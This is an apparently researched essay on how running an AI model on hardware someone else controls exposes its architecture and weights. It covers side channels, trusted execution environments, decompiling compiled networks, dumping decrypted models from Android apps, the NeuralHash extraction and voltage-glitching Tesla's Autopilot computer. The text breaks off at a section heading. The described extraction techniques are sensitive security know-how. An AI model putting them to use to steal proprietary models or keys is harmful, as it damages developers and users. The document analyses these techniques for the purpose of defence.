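# How running an AI model exposes its architecture, and what physical security can protect

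## Architecture, weights and the reasons for keeping a design secret

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a design for a calculation and a very large set of numbers that the calculation uses. Training finds the numbers, and the company that paid for the training often wants to keep the result secret. To run the model, a machine must hold both the design and the numbers in a form it can compute with, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read them. The risk is fairly small on the company's own computers in a locked building, but much larger on a customer's phone, in a car, or on a server in somebody else's data centre. Physical security here means protecting the model from people who can open, probe or administer the machine, for instance with chips that encrypt their memory, casings that erase secrets when someone opens them, or guards at the door.

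A model's design, or architecture, consists of its operations, their order and connections, and the sizes of its layers. Its weights are the numbers learned during training. It is useful to distinguish the two because many defences hide the weights but leave the architecture exposed.

### What a layer computes

A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Text, sound or an image enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns one list into another. To produce each outgoing number, the most common kind of layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds another learned number called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In symbols, *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list, *W* the grid of weights, *b* the biases, *f* the fixed function and *y* the outgoing list.

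For example, a layer might have two inputs and two outputs, with an *f* that replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1. The first output has weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1, which gives 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. The second has weights −1 and 1 and a bias of 0, which gives −3 + 1 + 0 = −2, and *f* turns that into 0. The layer therefore passes on 0.5 and 0. The four weights and two biases came from training, and from here on "weights" includes the biases. The rest is architecture, which here means the number of inputs and outputs, the multiplication and addition, and the replacement of negative results with zero.

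Real layers work the same way but are much larger. A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and outputs 4,096 needs 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million, but its description is still two sizes and the name of an operation. Language models also use other kinds of layer, most importantly attention, which mixes the numbers belonging to different words in a text. Attention layers also have a short description and a huge number of learned values.

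### Four things a thief might take

People tend to use "the model" to mean not only the architecture and weights but also the inference code and the training recipe. Inference code is the software that runs the architecture on hardware by moving weights to the chip, scheduling operations and managing memory. The training recipe is everything that went into finding the weights, from the choice and cleaning of the data to the training algorithm and its settings. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, makes a similar distinction. In its definition of open-source AI, a model consists of architecture, parameters (the weights and similar values) and inference code. To meet the definition, a developer must also release the training code and information about the data, which are listed separately from the model.

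To run a model, a machine needs the architecture, the weights and the inference code, but not the training recipe. A break-in at that machine therefore puts the recipe at much less risk than the rest, though some risk remains because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

What a thief gains depends on what is stolen. Weights and the architecture they fit make a working model. A thief with only the architecture still has to collect data and pay for a training run, because a network with random weights produces noise, but can skip the search through designs that someone else tried and rejected. Inference code makes a model cheaper to run. It may include a good method of quantisation (storing each weight in fewer bits) or a scheme in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. The training recipe helps the thief train later models.

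RAND, an American research organisation, uses the broader term "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term includes architectural ideas, training methods, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it efficiently. It does not cover weights or raw data.

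### A kilobyte against fourteen gigabytes

Mistral 7B is a public language model with roughly seven billion weights. In *mistral-7B-v0.1-hf*, a user's copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the configuration file, which records the layer sizes and similar choices, takes up 582 bytes. The weights fill two files of 9.94 and 4.54 gigabytes, close to the 14 gigabytes expected for seven billion weights at two bytes each. They take up about 25 million times as much space as the configuration. Quantisation narrows the gap but leaves it very large. NVIDIA's *Mistral-7B Chat Int4*, which uses only four bits per weight, has 3.93 gigabytes of weights and an 891-byte configuration file.

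This comparison slightly understates how much information it takes to describe an architecture. A configuration file needs only a few hundred bytes because it can name a known family of designs, and public software already contains the code for that family. A really new architecture would need its own code, or at least a clear explanation, which would take more than a kilobyte but still be tiny next to the weights.

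Suppose an attacker can get information out of a protected machine, but only at one byte per second. Copying the configuration file would take less than ten minutes, while copying the weights would take about 460 years. At a thousand bytes per second, the configuration would take less than a second and the weights more than five months. A channel too slow to leak the weights can therefore leak the full design, so limiting how much data can leave a building does a lot to protect the weights but almost nothing to protect the architecture.

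Research on side channels is consistent with this arithmetic. A side channel is information that a computation gives off as it runs, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory access. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, reviewing the field for the blog Computer Architecture Today, writes that attacks using side channels have recovered architectures "across the board" and, on small devices, the weights of simple networks. In his assessment, no existing side channel recovers the weights of large language models in a scalable and predictable way.

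People can also leak design secrets in conversation. Twenty experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attested that an idea like the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but there is little reason to doubt it. A complete custom training pipeline is harder to leak this way because it can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which gives it some protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

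### At rest, in transit, in use

How well encryption keeps people from reading a model depends on where the data are. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group that promotes hardware-based data protection. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes three states. Data are at rest in storage, in transit when crossing a network, and in use when a processor is working on them.

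Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored on disk or sent to another computer, because a thief or eavesdropper without the key cannot read them. But a computer usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Encryption replaces each number with a scrambled one, and arithmetic on scrambled numbers gives garbage. The layer in the example above multiplies 3 by 0.5, which it cannot do with an ordinary ciphertext of 0.5. Once decrypted, the weights sit in memory as plain numbers, along with the instructions for combining them. Special schemes do allow arithmetic on encrypted data, but the Confidential Computing Consortium rates their speed as low. *Confidential computing*, from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes the same remaining risk for cloud services in general, which is that unauthorised people see or change data while a computer processes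 it in clear text.

Ordinary encryption protects a model in storage and on the network, but not while the model is running. The industry's main answer is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine and its administrator.

Under the Consortium's 2022 definition, every TEE gives some assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data inside it and cannot alter the code. Keeping the code secret is optional, and the Consortium's example of code that might need it is an algorithm regarded as intellectual property. Weights are data, but an architecture is data if it sits in a configuration file and code if a programmer has written it into the software. A developer who buys a TEE to hide a design therefore has to check whether it also keeps code secret.

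The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that developers can keep proprietary AI models confidential by encrypting the whole software package, at the strictest of its three levels of adoption. The Consortium also concedes that confidential computing does not stop all physical attacks and relies in part on the physical security of the data centre.

### The case for secrecy

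To estimate how much a design is worth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose report RAND published on 20 July 2026, start from a measurement of progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. Over that period, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain in effective compute each year, so a developer using this year's methods can do with one chip what would have taken about three with last year's. The computing power used to train frontier models also grew about fivefold a year. Multiplied together, the two gains raise effective compute about fifteenfold a year.

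The threefold figure covers all algorithmic progress, published and unpublished. Architecture is only part of that, so stealing one company's layer design would not triple anybody's computing power. The figure is a useful measure of what is at stake across the field, but it does not show how much any single secret is worth.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget, at least partly because of better algorithms. They also note that DeepSeek's own figure of 5.6 million dollars covered only compute for the final training run, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well over 500 million. The case supports the claim that good methods can partly make up for scarce hardware, but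 it doesn't show what a thief would gain, because no theft was involved.

The stronger part of their argument, to my reader's eye and probably to a security officer's, is the contrast with weights.

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it, adapt it and make money from it immediately, without doing any research. A stolen insight is not useful by itself, but the thief can apply it to each new generation of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model with people's judgements of its answers, before its inventors published it. The adversary would have had no model to deploy, but could have used the method to make all their later language models more usable.

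All of this assumes a thief with chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them can perhaps sell the insight to someone better equipped, or use it to fill a particular gap. An insight that carries over between models and tasks is also a more attractive target than one that suits a single niche.

A second reason for secrecy is that knowing the architecture helps an attacker target the model itself. Security researchers call an attacker who knows both the architecture and the weights "white-box", and one who knows only part, such as the architecture, "grey-box". In his review for Computer Architecture Today, Rakin treats the architecture as the necessary first step, because recovered weights are useless to someone who does not know how they fit together. An attacker who knows the architecture can train a copy that behaves like the original on the inputs they care about, and coarse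 facts about the real weights, such as how many are zero, help with training the copy. White-box knowledge then makes it easier to craft inputs that fool the model or to work out what was in its training data.

### The case against

The designs of many models are already public. Microsoft's catalogue page *mistralai-Mistral-7B-v01* lists the main architectural choices of Mistral 7B. Rakin observes that most practical applications use some version of an existing design, so "recovering" the architecture often means identifying which one. Even the examples of valuable insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collect come almost entirely from published papers. This is weak evidence that few valuable insights remain secret, because the collection could not include insights that are still secret.

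Secret insights also lose their advantage over time, because a better method may replace them or another laboratory may discover them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. Expensive protection makes little sense for the short-lived ones, though a developer may not know in advance which those are.

Sharing a design also has benefits. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation project, argues that open models, whose architecture, weights and information about the data are all published, let people innovate faster and avoid repeating each other's work. The Open Source Initiative also cites transparency and the freedom to study and change a system. Both organisations exist to promote openness and so are not neutral, but the history of the transformer supports their argument, because much later research built on its published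 design.

Secrecy may also fail to stop a design from spreading. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently, and that controlling what turns models into harms matters more in the long run. A developer who accepts these conclusions could still want secrecy for the delay it may provide.

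Whether wide diffusion is good on balance depends heavily on the insight. Some techniques improve medical reasoning, some make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and many improve everything at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question highly contested and take no position on which insights developers should keep secret. Their five security levels describe what it would take to protect an insight from a given adversary, once someone has decided it is worth protecting.

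## The argument that running a model unencrypted reveals its design

Plaintext inference is the ordinary way of running a model, with its structure and weights sitting unencrypted in memory that the machine's controller can read. The argument that this gives away the architecture has four premises:

1. Hardware can compute a model only if it has the model's operations, their shapes (the sizes of the grids of numbers involved) and their order.
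2. In plaintext inference, this information sits in readable form in the machine's memory, files or code.
3. Whoever controls the machine can read it.
4. What they read is enough to rebuild the architecture.

If all four premises hold, nobody can run a model unencrypted on someone else's machine and keep its design secret. Premise 4 needs the most qualification, because it depends on the form the model takes on the machine and on what counts as rebuilding.

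### What the hardware needs

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes running a model as carrying out a long list of mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplication, and calls the order and layout of those operations "essentially the model architecture". By that description, premise 1 is almost true by definition, because a machine can't run the model without having the operations, their sizes and their order.

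The small layer in the previous section had four weights and two biases. With one bias per output, those six numbers could also belong to a layer with five inputs and one output, or to a layer with one input and three outputs. A processor therefore needs instructions that specify the layer's shape.

A computer can run a model using any sequence of operations that gives the same results as the designer's original version. This matters when software has rewritten the model for a particular chip.

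Homomorphic encryption, which is slow but allows arithmetic on encrypted data, is at most a partial exception. It hides the numbers but ordinarily not the sequence of operations, which the machine needs to run the model.

Large models also run across many chips, so someone who controls only one chip may see only part of the model. This helps protect the weights more than the architecture, because most language models repeat the same kind of layer dozens of times, and one layer can reveal much of the design.

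### Where the design sits, and who can read it

A machine may hold the design in a configuration file, in source code or in compiled machine instructions. Source code is the easiest to follow. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, includes code for Gemma 3n, a Google model built for phones. The code runs the layers in order, passing each one the results so far and a small extra input specific to that layer. Anyone who opens the file can follow this without seeing the weights. Google has published Gemma 3n's design, but a company's private inference code has to contain the same kind of instructions.

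Compiled instructions are much harder for a person to understand, but they are still readable in the sense that premise 2 requires. The processor can carry them out, and someone with access to memory can copy them.

On an ordinary computer, the kernel (the core of the operating system) manages the memory of every program. An administrator who controls the kernel can copy that memory, or pause a program and follow it step by step. In a trusted execution environment, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, the kernel cannot read the protected memory, and the hardware disables breakpoints, traces and counters. The AI chip's own debugging features, such as memory dumps, must also be disabled, because they could otherwise defeat the protection.

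Premise 3 therefore holds for an ordinary machine and someone with full control of it, and most hardware defences are designed to make it false. Possessing a machine does not always give someone full control. A phone's owner usually starts without administrator rights over its operating system, and a cloud company can restrict what its own staff can access. The premise applies to people who have administrator rights, gain them through an attack, or have the equipment to read the memory directly.

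### Reading an architecture from a list of sizes

Suppose an attacker copies a weight file but not the configuration file. Weight files normally label each matrix (a grid of numbers) and record its dimensions. This one has an embedding matrix of 32,000 by 4,096, an output matrix of the same size, and 32 layers with identical contents:

| Matrices in one layer | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
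| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| Feed-forward (three) | 14,336 × 4,096 each | 176,160,768 |
| Whole layer | | 218,103,808 |

Multiplying the last figure by 32 gives 6,979,321,856. The embedding and output matrices add 131,072,000 each, for a total of 7,241,465,856, or about 7.24 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 14.48 gigabytes, the combined size of the two Mistral 7B weight files in the previous section. The dimensions used in this calculation are Mistral 7B's.

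The embedding matrix has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Its 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns show that the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and that the model represents each one as a list of 4,096 numbers. At the end of the model, the output matrix turns such a list into a score for every possible next token.

The feed-forward part of a layer works on each token separately. In its simplest form, it has one matrix that expands the token's list of numbers (here from 4,096 to 14,336) and another that shrinks it again, with a fixed function in between. A third matrix of the same size points to a gated feed-forward block. In that design, two matrices expand the list separately, one of the results goes through the fixed function, and the layer multiplies the two lists number by number. The remaining matrix then shrinks the product. In symbols, *y* = *W*₃(*f*(*W*₁*x*)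 ⊙ *W*₂*x*), where *f* is the fixed function and ⊙ is number-by-number multiplication. The sizes don't prove this, since a designer could have added the two lists instead, but gating is the standard design with three such matrices.

The sizes of the attention matrices also reveal that the model uses grouped-query attention, which engineers use to reduce the memory needed for long texts. For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. Models do this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each using its own part of the lists. In the original transformer, the queries, keys and values were all equally long. In this model, the queries add up to 4,096 numbers and the keys to only 1,024. A head can compare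 a query with a key only if they have the same length, so every four query heads must share one set of keys. This saves memory because the model stores fewer keys and values.

### What the sizes leave open

The matrix sizes reveal that four query heads share each set of keys and values, but not how many heads there are. The matrices would be the same size whether the 4,096 query numbers made up 32 heads of 128 numbers each with 8 sets of keys and values, 64 heads of 64 with 16 sets, or 16 heads of 256 with 4 sets.

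The activation function, *f*, is fixed and has no weights, so a list of sizes doesn't reveal it. The list doesn't reveal the positional settings either. Many models represent word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position, and a number called the base frequency sets how fast the angle changes with position. The attention window, which is how far back attention reaches from each token, only determines which comparisons the machine carries out.

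The machine needs all of this to produce the right output, so the configuration or the code has to supply it. A copy of a Gemma 3n configuration on Hugging Face, for example, lists 8 query heads and 2 sets of keys and values. In the layers that use local attention, which covers only recent tokens, the window is 512 tokens and the base frequency is 10,000. The base frequency is 1,000,000 in the other layers.

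An attacker who had the weights without these settings could still try the likely ones. Only a few head counts are plausible and only a few activation functions are common, and bad guesses usually produce bad text. Small mistakes are harder to notice. The engineering notes in pccx's *Gemma 3N* describe scaling rules in that model, such as dividing a sum by the square root of 2. A copy with a wrong rule still runs, but its output gradually departs from the original's. An attacker who controls the original machine can catch such errors by running both models on the same input and comparing the results, layer by layer if necessary.

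### Working out Gemma 3n from its released file

Google released a preview of Gemma 3n on 20 May 2025. The two versions had 5 and 8 billion parameters but needed only about as much memory as ordinary models with 2 and 4 billion. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) attributed the saving to "Per-Layer Embeddings" but did not explain how these worked. People could download the model, but only in a compiled format.

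In *Gemma 3n preview*, a Hacker News discussion that month, one programmer could find the term only in the announcement. Others guessed that each layer had a small add-on matrix of the kind Apple used, or that Google had given a confusing name to a different feature. Somebody then extracted the model's dimensions, which suggested a table that turned each of about 262,000 possible tokens into 256 numbers. From this, the programmer who had asked about the term concluded that every layer receives a small embedding of the token directly, in addition to the previous layer's results.

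This would explain the memory saving. A layer needs only one row of its table for each token, so the rest can stay in slower storage. A table of 262,144 by 256 has about 67 million parameters. The copy of the configuration on Hugging Face lists 30 layers, so about 2 billion parameters in total can stay out of fast memory.

Google's documents support this reading. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, the device can keep the per-layer data in fast storage, outside the model's working memory, and add it as each layer runs. *Gemma3n E4B*, a documentation page for Google DeepMind's software library, lists a per-layer input of 256 numbers among the model's settings. *Gemma 4* (Willison, 2026), written when Google released the successor model, quotes documentation that describes the technique as a small embedding for every token in each layer.

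A programmer using the name antimatter15 attempted a fuller reconstruction. The evidence for it is weaker because it comes from a third-party summary, SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*. The released file was an archive of compiled components. The programmer extracted their low-level operations and translated them into PyTorch, a standard toolkit for writing neural networks, with help from the language models Claude and Gemini. The reported features include LAuReL, a narrow side branch in each layer that needs about a sixteenth of the weights of a full matrix.

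*Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025), Google's guide to the full release on 26 June, named LAuReL as part of the design. Google DeepMind's published settings give the branch a width ("rank") of 64. For a model that represents each token as 2,048 numbers, two matrices of 2,048 by 64 have 262,144 weights in total, a sixteenth of the 4,194,304 in a full matrix. The project had also guessed that the image-processing part was based on a network called MobileNetV4. This was close, since the part is MobileNet-V5, which uses building blocks from V4.

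According to the summary, Google had not yet released the audio weights, which suggests that the programmer did the work before the June guide appeared, but the date is not certain. The resulting code was a draft that needed more work before it could run. The need for it ended soon afterwards, when Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) announced on 26 June that the main open-source libraries, whose code anyone can read, supported the model.

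Volunteers recovered an unexplained design feature of this model from the released file within days, mostly from its dimensions. Google was giving the model away and made no evident effort to hide how it worked, so we can infer little from this case about a developer who does try.

### Compiled models

The file used to reconstruct Gemma 3n contained an explicit list of operations. Some models instead reach a device as standalone programs in machine code, which are harder to analyze. If nobody could turn such a program back into a model, premise 4 would be false for it.

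Developers normally write a model as a graph of named operations, which a deep-learning compiler translates into instructions for a particular processor. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the compiler first simplifies the graph by merging neighbouring operations and calculating in advance whatever doesn't depend on the input. It then generates efficient code for each operation or merged group, and may rearrange the weights in memory to suit the chip. *The Devil is in the (Micro-) Architectures*, a talk by Chen, Liu and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, explains that the compiler also splits and reorders the loops that work through a large matrix. The finished program runs without any deep-learning library, so an attacker cannot identify its operations from calls to library functions.

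Merging steps can permanently erase information about the design. Suppose a designer adds a step that doubles the result of *Wx* + *b* before the layer applies *f*. A compiler can store 2*W* and 2*b* instead and drop the extra step. The program gives exactly the same answers, but nobody who reads it can tell whether the doubling was ever a separate step.

But compilation also leaves clues. Chen and colleagues point out that a compiler chooses its optimisations according to the type and size of each operation, so different operations have distinct loop patterns. More importantly, the compiled program still has to do the same mathematics. Code that replaces negative numbers with zero has to compare each number with zero, whichever compiler produced it.

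Liu and colleagues' decompiler, BTD, relies on this. It first uses a machine-learning classifier to label each function in the program with an operation, or with several if the compiler merged them. Next it runs the program on an input, which can be a meaningless image, and records which functions pass results to which. This gives the connections between layers. Finally it expresses each function's output as a formula over memory locations, such as a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. The pattern of locations gives the layer sizes and shows where the weights are stored.

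They tested BTD on 65 programs, made with eight compiler versions from Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. It recovered 59 correctly, and they say an experienced user could quickly fix three of the other six. It also recovered the 138 million parameters of VGG16, an image-recognition network, with an error rate below 0.1 per cent for one compiler and no errors for another.

The meaning of "correctly" matters for premise 4. When the compiler had not optimised the program, Liu and colleagues compared the recovered connections directly with the original graph and found a complete match. Optimisation changed the graph, so a direct comparison made little sense. They instead rebuilt each image model from the recovered description, compiled it again and compared its answers with the original's on 100 images. The labels matched, and the confidence scores matched up to rounding, apart from problems with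 one network, ResNet18. BTD therefore recovers a working equivalent of the architecture, which may differ from the designer's original diagram.

A working equivalent of the model is enough for many attacks. In 20 minutes, Liu and colleagues generated 151.4 times as many adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) with the recovered models as they could by only sending inputs to the program and observing its answers.

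The test models were small and none was a transformer. VGG16, the largest, has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Mistral 7B. BTD also works only on programs for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and many servers, and not on graphics chips, where large language models usually run. Liu and colleagues give practical reasons for this limit, chiefly a lack of tools to take apart programs for those chips. They also left deliberately obfuscated programs for future work.

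Later tools could remove some of these limits. DnD, a decompiler developed in parallel, covers several processor types. Liu and colleagues, whose own tool competes with DnD, say that it examines the effects of compiler optimisation less deeply. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a system that uses Ghidra, a general-purpose decompiler, to turn the program into something closer to source code, and a language model to identify the operations from the mathematics in that code. Unlike BTD's classifier, which had to learn from examples of compiled models, the language model needs no training on a particular compiler's output. This should make it easier to handle new compilers, and perhaps unfamiliar operations.

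*NeuroDeX* also assumes that any valid input uses the whole model. That is reasonable for a network that carries out the same operations every time, but it does not hold for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. An attacker would have to run more inputs through such a model or examine the unused code separately.

A truly new kind of layer is probably less of an obstacle to an attacker than it sounds. Liu and colleagues found that in compiled versions of an older type of language network, the compiler had broken the specialised layers into matrix multiplications and simple arithmetic, which BTD already recognised. An attacker can recover those pieces and run them without knowing what the designer intended. Similarly, the programmers discussing Gemma 3n knew the dimensions of a table and had several theories about its purpose.

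### What a complete copy leaves out

Liu and colleagues aim to recover a model's "full specification", which covers its operations and their connections, its dimensions, and its parameters, but not its training data. For Gemma 3n, the public description of the training data comes from a written section of Google DeepMind's *gemma 3n E4B it litert preview* (2025), the page that accompanies the released file. An attacker with the weights may be able to recover fragments of the data that the model memorised, but not the whole dataset or the rules the developer used to choose and clean it.

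There is also no general way to work out the order of the data or the settings of the training algorithm from the weights. Some parts of a design exist only during training. Dropout, for instance, switches off randomly chosen values so that a network does not depend too heavily on any of them. It does nothing when the finished model runs, so a compiler can remove it. A thief who trains a new model from the recovered architecture may get worse results without knowing why.

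Occasionally a training method does leave traces in the weights. Sanseviero and Ballantyne explain that Google trained the larger Gemma 3n so that it contains a smaller working model. The larger model's feed-forward blocks are 16,384 numbers wide, and a developer can extract the smaller model by cutting them to 8,192 and skipping some layers. Somebody with only the weights would see the full width, and could discover the nested model by cutting the matrices and testing what remained, but only if they thought to try it.

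Failed experiments and the reasons for a design are harder still to recover. Google DeepMind's published settings for Gemma 3n set activation sparsity to 0.95 in the first ten layers and zero in the other 25. This appears to make the early layers discard all but about the largest 5 per cent of certain intermediate values. A thief can copy these numbers exactly but cannot tell from them whether Google tried eight layers or fifteen, or what went wrong if it did. That hardly matters for running the same model or training another of the same size, but a thief who wants to scale the design up or combine it with other ideas may have to repeat some of the experiments.

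## Edge devices, where the attacker can own the machine

An edge device is a machine, such as a phone, car, camera or robot, that runs a model where people use it, outside the model owner's control. Some products have to run the model locally. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives driving and robotics as examples, because a car cannot wait for an answer from a distant server. Local models also keep users' photos and messages on their own devices and save the developer the cost of running servers. However, the developer has to hand the model to everyone who buys the product.

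### What ownership changes

Unlike someone attacking a server, an attacker who buys an edge device doesn't have to find a way in or avoid being noticed. They can take the device home, work on it for years, and buy another if they destroy it. They can also have a machine repeat a failing attack until it works.

Phone owners can often gain administrator rights by jailbreaking, which means using a flaw to remove the maker's restrictions. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting language models on phones, gives this as the reason storing a model there risks leaking it.

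Developers can regain a little oversight by making the device report to them. *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps*, a guide from the security company Cossack Labs, recommends checking that a phone is unmodified before sending it a model, and watching for accounts that download the model unusually often. This should stop careless attackers. The guide acknowledges that a persistent attacker can alter the app to skip its own checks, and that many edge devices have little or no internet access.

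An attacker also needs to open only one copy of a product to learn its model's architecture, because every copy contains the same design. Cossack Labs recommends a separate encryption key for each model and user, so that a key taken from one phone doesn't unlock the file on another. But separate keys don't keep the architecture secret once someone has opened one copy.

Stolen weights gradually lose value if the developer releases better ones in the next update, but an update can't take back a stolen design, especially if the new version uses it too. Old versions also stay in circulation. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 Apple model files, more than half of them from system images that anyone can download. One image, of the iPhone software iOS 12 from 2018, contained five models.

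### Why encrypting the file is not enough

To protect the model file, Cossack Labs recommends keeping it encrypted on the device and decrypting it only just before use. On an ordinary phone, the app obtains the key, decrypts the file into readable memory and passes the result to an inference engine, the software that runs the model's layers.

An attacker with administrator rights only has to wait until the app loads the model. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) says that most inference engines are open source, so it is fairly easy to find the function that loads a model and copy whatever passes through it. The same method works on an app that downloads its model each time and never saves it.

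Encryption helps against someone who has only the app's installation file. If the attacker owns the device, the defender has to hide the key instead of the model, and the device needs both the key and the encrypted model to run it.

This would be different if the key and the decrypted model stayed in hardware that the owner could not read, such as the protected area that Arm's TrustZone provides in many phone chips. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had not adopted the research designs for doing this. Some of these designs may not hide the architecture anyway. Saini and colleagues attack several schemes for language models, and they assume that the attacker knows the complete architecture from the start.

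### A survey of Android apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. They checked which models were encrypted by measuring each file's entropy, or unpredictability. Encrypted data are almost indistinguishable from random bytes, so their entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

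In 602 of the apps, or 41 per cent, the models were unencrypted, and anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. Only 26 per cent of the machine-learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66 per cent on 360 Mobile Assistant, the larger of the two Chinese samples. Of the 6,522 individual models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65 per cent, although the paper reports 77 per cent.

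They then tried to extract encrypted models from 82 apps running on their own phones. Their tool copied blocks of memory, usually just before the app released them, when the app had finished decrypting the model but had rarely erased it. Only 29 apps ran a model during the test, partly because many lending and banking apps first required a local phone number or bank account. The tool obtained models from 18 of the 29, or 62 per cent (the paper gives 66). Extracting these models often exposed other apps' models too, because 347 apps used the same ones.

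The tool recognised decrypted models partly by their architecture, searching memory for words like "conv1" and "relu", which are common names for a type of layer and an activation function. One lending app had encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too. This made no difference, because the app had to undo all of it before using the models.

The 82 apps were not a random sample, so 62 per cent is not an estimate for all encrypted apps. The attack was also deliberately simple, so the 11 failures don't show that those models were safe. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies, and five replied. One was waiting for hardware that could encrypt its models securely.

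Later studies suggest that reading memory is less reliable than these results imply. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Attacks on memory and side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. The review also covers DeMistify, a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. An attacker can reuse a model without understanding it, so the DeMistify result is better evidence that attackers can steal working models than that they can steal designs.

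### NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check users' photos for known child sexual abuse material. The system relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a short code and is meant to give slightly altered copies the same code.

On 18 August, a programmer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a working copy. The programmer said the model was already on people's phones, in components with deliberately uninformative names (quoted in iClarified, *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3*, 2021). The programmer exported it to ONNX, an open format for neural networks, and rebuilt the system in Python. The network was a MobileNetV3, a design that Google researchers had published in 2019.

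People could now test NeuralHash themselves. *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), on Schneier on Security, reported that in early tests a picture's code stayed the same when the picture was resized or compressed, but not when it was cropped or rotated. Within hours, someone claimed to have made two different images with the same code, according to reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) on Michael Tsai's blog.

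Apple replied that this was not the final version, and AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* adds that Apple did not intend to use that version. The final version might have been better protected. But Apple had put a readable version on customers' phones before it announced the system, and the disguised names only delayed its discovery.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

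Tesla protects its driver-assistance computer, Autopilot, much more carefully than most phone apps protect their models. But in 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin gained full control of it by voltage glitching, which means briefly lowering a chip's supply voltage so that it makes a mistake. If the voltage drops while the chip is checking whether its start-up software is genuine, the chip may accept software it should reject.

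The abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* reports that the speakers could extract any code and user data, as well as cryptographic keys, including one that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. It does not claim that they extracted a driving model.

*Glitching AP4*, the slides for a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, covers the next version of the computer and deals with the models more directly. It reports that mostly the same attack worked and that the team found no new defences against it. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded. At about 33 attempts per second, the series took half an hour, with a success every six seconds on average. An administrator would presumably notice a server behaving like this, but an attacker who has the circuit board on their own desk can keep trying unobserved.

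Tesla avoided the main weakness of the phone apps. The car downloads its weights in encrypted form and decrypts them only inside protected memory that belongs to the neural-network processor. But the key to the weights passes unencrypted through the memory of another processor on the same chip, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the things an attacker can extract. Someone with that key and the downloaded files could decrypt the weights without breaking into the protected memory. The chip's most basic keys seem to have remained safe. The researchers recommend keeping keys in hardware slots, which let the chip use a key without exposing it to software.

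The slides describe encryption for the weights but not for the programs that run them. The earlier attack gave access to any code on the computer, so an attacker could probably read the network's operations too, though the researchers do not report reconstructing the network.

### Phones and browsers in 2025 and 2026

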